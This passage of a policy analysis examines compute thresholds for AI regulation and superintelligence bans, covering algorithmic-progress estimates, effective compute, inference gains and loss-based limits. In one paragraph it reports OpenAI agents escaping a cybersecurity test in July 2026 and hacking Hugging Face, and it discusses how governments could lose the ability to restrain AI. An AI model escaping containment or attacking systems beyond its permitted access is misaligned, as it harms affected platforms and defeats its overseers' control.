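Heim and Koessler's main defense of using a measure as rough as compute is that a better test comes later. That defense does not carry over to a ban, because if nobody may train the model, nobody can test it and discover that the restriction was unnecessary. The drafters of a ban can still use Heim and Koessler's reasons for measuring compute in the first place.

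### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published a well-known critique of compute thresholds in July 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on her essay, criticizes both steps in the argument for thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. According to the primer, thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because good evidence connects the measured quantity to the harm, as with low birth weight and a baby's health. Regulators have no comparable evidence for 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

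The primer notes that developers can improve a model by removing duplicates from its training data, tuning it after pretraining, or giving it tools and access to documents. New designs, such as the 2017 transformer on which today's language models are built, have also brought major advances. The primer also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

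That comparison exaggerates the gap, because parameters are only one factor in training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. The standard formula gives

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute, which is still a large difference for models released about seven months apart. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would have permitted the better model and forbidden the weaker one.

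Cohere's primer argues that a model's danger depends not only on compute but also on its data, its safety training and the setting in which people use it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold even though US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Missing such risks is a serious problem for a law about misuse, but it matters less for a ban on superintelligence, whose drafters fear the capability itself, however carefully the developer has tuned the model.

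Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant difficulties but misjudged the purpose of a threshold. They treat it as a filter that only has to select models for closer evaluation, not determine how dangerous they are. If it selects a harmless model, the later evaluation will clear it. This is a good answer to the objection that a threshold catches harmless models, but not to the objection that it misses dangerous ones, because evaluators never examine the models below it. The Carnegie Endowment warned in October 2025 that better algorithms could let developers train more capable and riskier models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

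### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, stated that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used considerably less. In McCandlish's wording, which Vladimir Nesov quotes in a reply to backslashN, the models below 10^26 FLOP include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

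According to IT之家, McCandlish says compute tracks frontier progress less accurately than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, capabilities could advance even faster without much larger training runs. A rule that relies only on the 10^26 threshold could therefore miss strong models, so McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

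McCandlish gave the example of OpenAI agents that escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. He said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left this incident outside the rules. The example is weaker evidence than the figures for Claude. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident fell short of the reporting threshold in SB 53, but a reporting threshold can refer to the harm done as well as to the compute used. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so it had no direct knowledge of how much compute OpenAI's models took.

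The statement covers most Claude models, but not all. Nesov notes that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could still have totals above 10^26, and suspects that the models below it include several versions of the less powerful Claude Opus. Even so, a threshold meant to cover the frontier has already failed if a developer can advance the frontier with models that stay below it.

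The proposed bans with the highest caps are the most open to criticism. Aguirre and Miotti et al. would both forbid training at 10^27 FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a tenth of that, so these two proposals would at most have required a license for them.

backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than its designers assumed, smaller clusters that nobody watches become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

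Nesov is less pessimistic and says the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training improvements made in 2026 are worth a factor of about three. If so, a developer with those improvements would still need around 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap. Nesov's earlier guess for Claude Opus was about four times too high, so the actual margin could be smaller.

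### 10^25 or 10^26?

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. McCandlish said that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If Anthropic does train more efficiently, it has more models that are highly capable despite using relatively little training compute, and a lower threshold would bring them under the rules.

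David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to a 10^25 FLOP threshold on November 30, four days before the disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Rules written for the most advanced systems would then also apply to small firms and independent developers, which could absorb the cost less easily than rich companies.

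The disclosure undermines Sacks's factor of a hundred, at least for Anthropic, which was advancing the frontier in 2026. Most of its models from that year are less than ten times above the proposed line of 10^25, and Fable 5.0 is thirty times above it, if Nesov is right. The factor may fit other companies' largest models, whose totals are secret. It may also fit the next generation, since Nesov expects the larger model that Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27.

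Sacks's point about costs is stronger. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^25 would cost roughly ten million. That price excludes hobbyists but not start-ups, and it will keep falling.

A disclosure law can solve most of the problem by adding a second condition, such as California's revenue test. Anthropic's proposal also covers large developers, so a start-up that crossed 10^25 FLOP could stay exempt from the heavier obligations. A ban cannot make this exception, because a superintelligence built by a company with no revenue would be just as dangerous.

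California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027 on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The governor's office has meanwhile proposed rules that depend less on the size of a training run. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends setting baseline standards for all AI companies and giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

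### What reinforcement learning does to the link

Heim and Koessler would exclude later training from the compute count, but they cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model pretrained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, would perform like one pretrained with 10^26 FLOP.

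California and New York count reinforcement learning, a growing share of training, in their compute totals. But an operation used for reinforcement learning affects a model differently from one used for pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the size of the difference.

In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. There are around 100,000 possible tokens, so finding out which one comes next conveys at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model has become good at guessing. In reinforcement learning on a task with a checkable answer, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. That result conveys at most one bit, and a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens for each problem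 from a mathematics competition, so it gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person more than an hour, the figure could be less than one bit per million tokens. The post estimates that reinforcement learning provides a thousand to a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

These are upper limits on what the model could learn, and it may have learned less. The information also varies in value. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt at a task succeeded, but much of pretraining goes into predicting the exact wording of sentences that hardly matter.

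The record of reinforcement learning suggests that regulators should not give it a low weight just because it provides models with little information. DeepMind's systems for Go and Atari games became far better than people at the games they practised, though what they learned rarely helped them with another game. The Oxford Martin post predicts a milder version in language models, with large gains in the areas developers choose to train and smaller ones elsewhere. A compute total that includes a lot of reinforcement learning could overstate a model's general ability and understate its ability in the chosen area. Understating that ability is a problem for a ban because developers have concentrated on mathematics and software engineering, which are close to the skills needed for AI research.

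### Capability that arrives after training

Extra inference is harder to include, because it adds nothing to training compute under any definition. The simplest form is repeated sampling: the model attempts a problem many times and software keeps an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

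A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300, without any further training. This assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer, which is easy for a mathematical proof in a proof-checking language and difficult for a political strategy. Models can also reason for longer before answering, which helps with problems that no number of quick guesses would solve.

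*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes two further ways capability can grow at the point of use. Developers turn models with modest abilities into effective agents by putting them inside software that gives them tools, memory and repeated chances to act. They also compress abilities that once needed a data center into small models that run on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. The training thresholds in the EU and in President Biden's order impose no duties on inference.

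Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses enough inference. These figures aren't based on measurements, and the trade-off between training and inference surely varies by task. But the draft treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, so if the example held for a dangerous ability, the treaty would permit a model that could reach that ability. The treaty also lets people keep using models that predate it, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and some of these may have abilities that only heavy inference would bring out.

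The paper assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. At least one major provider already runs the technology behind fifteen of them commercially. But Ansari rates none of them as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and treaty inspectors have to plan for a state that has signed the treaty and means to break it. Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training, since inspectors may have to look at what individual users ask. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen and add rules for inference. For a ban, a limit on computing speed may be more practical, since it covers inference too.

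### Too many models above the line

Conversely, a fixed threshold can catch models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed the European and American thresholds.

| Training compute | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
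| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They first projected the total compute available for AI, using median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Under these assumptions, each year adds more models above a fixed compute threshold than the year before.

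The forecast depends on outside estimates of training compute, and the December disclosure showed that estimates for Claude had been too high. It also assumes that developers will keep putting their growing resources into larger training runs. If more of their progress comes from algorithms instead, fewer models will cross 10^26, and more of the strong models will fall just below it. Crowell & Moring's remark in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 is consistent with that, but the forecast is for the end of 2028 and could still come true.

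Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold would be more stable. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This would suit a disclosure law meant to follow the leading companies. It would be a poor trigger for a ban, because each new largest run would raise the threshold for everyone else. If the ban did stop the largest run from growing, the threshold would become fixed.

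Under a ban, the forecast is better read as a rough measure of how many models the world would give up. The cap of 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would prevent about 135 of the releases in the median forecast. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by 2028, and some would be useful and harmless. The cap can therefore stop many ordinary products while a more efficient developer trains a dangerous model below it.

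### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's ideal compute limit would allow the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would waste a huge amount of value, but thinks setting it too high could be fatal. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance.

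When MIRI drafted its treaty, it did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought some might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI therefore set the treaty's cap below the compute used to train some models that were already in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train either again from scratch.

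This reasoning supports a low cap but not 10^24 in particular, and MIRI says it is not tied to that figure. One reason to set the cap lower is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and the drafters expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can find 100,000 chips on a 10^26 run much more easily than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run. The treaty starts monitoring at 10^22 so that hobbyists and ordinary scientific users will not cross the line by accident. A group of sixteen H100s, just at the limit for monitoring, would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10^24. MIRI thinks inspectors might notice a run of that length but admits they probably could not reliably find a cluster that small.

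The choice also depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. Someone worried about job losses might want to stop any model from surpassing existing ones. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and hopes that the dangerous level is some way above the current frontier. But it cannot tell how far above, so it recommends a cap below the frontier.

Besides capping training compute, the treaty would restrict research on algorithms and, to some extent, improvements in data quality. Inspectors of monitored training runs would probably work from a list of methods that existed before the agreement and treat anything newer as a violation. If this worked, it would hold algorithms and data quality constant, as scaling laws assume, and compute would track capability better under the ban than it does now. MIRI describes the result as two gambles: that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence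 with the old methods, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with methods discovered illegally.

This makes the compute limit depend on research restrictions, which are much harder to enforce. A training run needs chips and electricity, while a better algorithm may need only a few people and some small experiments. MIRI acknowledges that the restrictions would become harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research were widely available, and McCandlish says that AI is already taking on more of this work. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, the cap would have to keep falling. MIRI cites older research in which the compute required for a given ability fell threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years, and MIRI thinks the recent decline has been much faster.

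A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that MIRI's threshold of 10^24 is far below anything that current regulators treat as frontier AI, so politicians might dismiss it as extreme. The reader also thought that political feasibility had determined the existing thresholds more than any safety analysis had, and MIRI agreed that its post was meant to supply that safety analysis.

The other objection concerns enforcement. The commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. A single H100 performs that many operations in about 28 hours, and no inspectors could monitor every chip in the world that closely. The commenter offers no evidence for the figure, but sensibly concludes that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low. If so little compute is enough, caps of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP both fail, so the choice between them matters only if building a superintelligence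 takes enough compute for someone to notice.

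## Can the measure be adjusted for better algorithms?

Effective compute is an attempt to make a FLOP threshold keep pace with better algorithms. It multiplies the operations in a training run by a factor for how much better training methods have become since a reference date:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency multiplier

Suppose a run of 10^24 FLOP with today's methods reaches a benchmark score that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP with methods from the reference date. The multiplier is then 4, and the run counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban could keep its compute threshold fixed and update the multiplier as algorithms improve.

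To estimate the multiplier, researchers choose a level of performance, either a loss or a benchmark score, and compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach it. The cleanest way is to train models with both methods, but this is too expensive for large models, so most estimates come from models that developers have already released. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Anson Ho, describes two ways of using them. Researchers can plot the models that reach a given score with the least compute and see how fast that compute falls over time, or they can fit an equation relating compute, date and performance across many models. The plots often rely on a handful of models and have occasionally given absurd results, such as the compute needed falling 30,000-fold in a year. The equations give inaccurate estimates if the assumed relationship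 is wrong.

The gain usually called "algorithmic progress" includes the effect of better training data, which Ho suspects accounts for most of it. The draft treaty's list of approved algorithms would not by itself stop a developer from assembling better data.

### How fast is the multiplier growing?

The standard figure of about three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, the paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6. The data used by Ho and colleagues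 cover only pretraining and end before developers began training models to reason at length. Their analysis also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false.

A newer estimate doubles the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve the problem that benchmarks wear out within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a model in which each score depends on the gap between the AI's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This put all the AI models on one scale. They then assumed that

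capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of using more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

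e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated rate of progress is very sensitive to k. It is a factor of about 4 per year if k comes from Llama 2 alone and about 20 if k comes from Llama 3.1 alone. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. For each capability level, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of progress across levels was 16× per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60×. For the following year, the post forecasts 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. These figures describe how quickly later developers can match existing capabilities with less compute. Unlike the first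 to reach a capability, they can train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an estimate at the low end. It studies a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. All contestants use the same data, so better data cannot help. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year, although some of the winning tricks probably work only on models of that size.

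In the Epoch AI post, Ho's own best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho adds that this estimate might change from day to day.

The rate also depends on the task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, evaluated thousands of model versions from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tasks, the limit they fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, but on mathematical reasoning it kept rising. At face value, this means the multiplier barely grew for those four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with sixfold yearly progress in general. A regulator who wanted one number would have to decide which abilities it should represent, and mathematics is a better guide than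 most to the skills that worry the drafters of a ban.

### What the choice does to a threshold

Take a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's cap, three years after the reference date:

at 3 times a year: 10^24 × 3³ = 2.7 × 10^25 reference FLOP

at 6 times a year: 10^24 × 6³ ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 reference FLOP

The cap would then permit a model equivalent to one trained at the reference date with compute somewhat above the EU's threshold if the lower estimate is right, or above the American states' threshold of 10^26 if the higher estimate is right. These results differ by a factor of eight, although both estimates come from serious studies with the same lead author.

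### Gains that depend on scale

All of this assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed for every training run by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this isn't true of the improvements that mattered most. They define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that if the old method uses C operations, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). When f(C) grows with C, any given multiplier applies only to runs of a particular size.

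They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times as much. Most of the other changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and those gains did not grow with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to larger runs. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 increased efficiency by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the factor may have been only about 20, or 1.3 per year. The transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data account for most of the progress at the larger scale.

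Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the pattern could change at the much larger scales a treaty would regulate. But whatever the exact figures, if one method's advantage grows with scale, a multiplier measured on frontier models will be too high for small runs.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the method used as the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs increases as the runs get larger. The same models are more efficient than ordinary transformers by a constant factor of two. A legal definition of effective compute would therefore have to specify a reference method as well as a reference date.

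In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses only invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson then shows how a company could get two different multipliers for the same year's progress.

| | Full-size comparison | Same-size comparison |
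|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25, the same as the 2025 model |
| Compute that 2025 methods would need for the same performance | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Multiplier | about 3.3 | 2.5 |

Davidson guesses that companies make the full-size comparison, and asks what would happen if AI systems improved their own algorithms while the supply of chips stayed roughly constant. A ban raises a similar question, because a cap also stops training runs from growing. The same-size comparison is therefore the right one for a ban, and it gives the lower multiplier. It would be a mistake to apply a rate measured on runs that grew from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP unchanged to a world where nobody may exceed 10^24.

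Slow past progress in algorithms for small training runs offers the drafters of a ban some reassurance, but it may not continue under a compute cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible explanation for it: developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they had ever more compute to spend. Under a long-term limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to future progress.

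### The companies' re-testing rules

AI companies' safety policies have already used effective compute to decide when to repeat safety tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one. It also required an assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic set this second threshold in months because it had no good way to measure those improvements.

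Under the policy, a model had K times the effective compute of the baseline model if it performed as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mixture of data sets, such as code and science, during pretraining. It called the method an open research question and said the company might replace the metric.

One clause resembled a ban's trigger. If Anthropic had a model that required stronger security, and could not yet provide that security or an adequate interim substitute, it would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, meaning one with at least the same effective compute. If a model in pretraining reached that level, the company would pause the run until the security was in place. So at least one developer thought it could track effective compute closely enough to stop its own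 training. But Anthropic was monitoring itself, and had its own methods, data and earlier models to compare with.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the fourfold rule. It schedules a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. A footnote on how to recognize a dramatic acceleration in AI research still combines compute growth with algorithmic progress. If compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would mean about 81-fold in a year. These figures are only an illustration, and no particular value triggers a duty.

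OpenAI also relies on assessing capabilities directly. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) focuses on three tracked areas of capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in the relevant laws.

Anthropic's reasons for no longer using the measure don't settle whether a ban should use it, because a company can test its own models whenever it likes, while a ban's monitor has to act earlier. They do suggest that the measure was awkward to use even for people with the best access to the data.

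### Could a monitor calculate it?

Effective compute tracks capability better than raw FLOP does. It would distinguish between two developers who each use 10^24 FLOP when one has much better methods. A raw count misses this difference, which Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures suggest is important. But an outsider cannot observe the multiplier that converts raw FLOP into effective compute.

To calculate the adjusted measure, a monitor needs to know how performance grows with compute under the reference method, and how well the developer's new method performs. A treaty body could establish the reference curve itself using published methods. To test the new method, it would need the developer's code and data, or the finished model. The draft treaty's inspectors would see the code and data of monitored runs, but they would still need experts to run experiments and interpret the results.

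Even an inspector with full access might not learn how much a new method helps in time. The inspector could train small models with the method and measure the gain, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that improvements whose value grows with scale may look modest in small experiments. Some might even make small models worse. The inspector would then approve a run based on a multiplier that was too low and discover the real one afterwards.

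An inspector also cannot adjust the measure by multiplying together the gains from known improvements, because the product can overstate the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured separately, the product was 21.7. When they combined the same improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9.

A treaty body could publish one multiplier for the whole field to avoid examining each developer, but it would fit individual cases poorly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on a broad knowledge test for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods, or roughly 3.5 times a year measured between the midpoints. But some developers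 were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Some of that spread may come from how the study estimated compute. Its formula, 6 × N × D, leaves out the compute spent on generating synthetic training data. Some models may also be tuned for tests of this kind. But with a 41-fold spread within one company, even a separate multiplier for each developer would often be badly wrong. Compute thresholds look more reliable at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute. Their data end in early 2025, however, before the models that Anthropic's disclosures describe.

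### Lowering the raw threshold every year

A field-wide multiplier has a simple equivalent. If the multiplier grows by a factor g each year, a fixed limit L on effective compute after t years is the same as a limit on raw FLOP of

L / g^t

A treaty can therefore leave effective compute out of its text and lower the FLOP threshold on a schedule. The monitor then needs only the raw FLOP count and the date, and developers know the limit years ahead. The table applies the different estimates to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. Its last column gives the time until the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins.

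| Estimate | Gain per year | Yearly cut in the cap | Cap after three years | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models, fixed data | 1.6 times | 38% | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (rounded) | 3 times | 67% | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 83% | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 90% | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 years |
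| MIRI, median | 16 times | 94% | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 98% | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

Once the cap drops below 10^22, the treaty forbids runs that it doesn't currently monitor, and inspectors would have to look for clusters of fewer than sixteen H100s. At the highest rate, a single H100 could reach the cap in under 80 minutes after three years. If MIRI's highest figure is anywhere near right for the abilities a ban is meant to prevent, a falling threshold delays them by only a year or two.

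That figure probably overstates the problem for a ban on superintelligence, because it measures how quickly others catch up with existing models, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence to copy. It is more relevant if the aim is to stop more people from acquiring an ability that frontier models already have. Three times a year looks too low in either case, because it leaves out post-training. Lowering the cap by about 83% a year, to match the sixfold estimate, is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for that rate is weak enough that a treaty shouldn't fix it permanently. After three years, the cap would be eight times lower than necessary if the true rate is three, and almost five times too high if it is ten.

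The treaty body would also have to revise the rate as the ban took effect, because all these figures come from a period when thousands of people were free to improve algorithms and publish their results. If research restrictions slowed progress, the treaty body would have trouble detecting it, since most estimates depend on a steady supply of new models with known compute, and the ban would cut off the largest ones. Secret improvements would not appear in the data.

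*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It cites a range of 3x to 60x per year for algorithmic progress and rates the effects of that progress as almost impossible to reverse. If the progress continues unchecked, Barnett expects compute-based controls to become infeasible at some point, for example when a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

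## Would pretraining loss or a lab's compute allocation make a better trigger?

Lowering a FLOP cap on a schedule requires guessing how fast algorithms will improve. Two proposals from November 2026 would avoid this by measuring something inside the company. One would limit pretraining loss, a pretrained model's error in predicting text or code it has not seen. The other would limit how much of a company's computing power goes into making models more capable. Both come from people who want to pace the frontier, which means having AI companies slow down together until they can oversee their models better. A ban has a stricter aim, but its inspectors could take the same measurements.

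### Why loss reflects both compute and algorithms

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

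OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes as cross-entropy loss calculated with natural logarithms, so the figures are not in bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which gives about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the model at 0.76. A perplexity of 2.7 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

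A developer can lower the loss with more chips, a better algorithm or better data, and the test result is the same whichever of them did it. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), six times as much compute changes the loss by a factor of

6^(−0.05) ≈ 0.91

This is a reduction of about 9%. An algorithm that makes training six times as compute-efficient reduces the loss by the same amount. A loss cap catches both the developer who used more compute and the one who used the better algorithm, while a FLOP cap catches only the first. With a loss cap, regulators would not need the multiplier that makes effective compute hard to calculate, and they would not have to tighten the limit every year to keep up with better pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally,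 who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

Loss is also available fairly early. It falls gradually during pretraining, so an inspector who tests the checkpoints can stop a run when the loss reaches the limit. Developers can forecast the final loss from smaller runs before the full run starts, although the forecast is less certain than a planned FLOP total.

### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later decline at 4 to 10 times as fast, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet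 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

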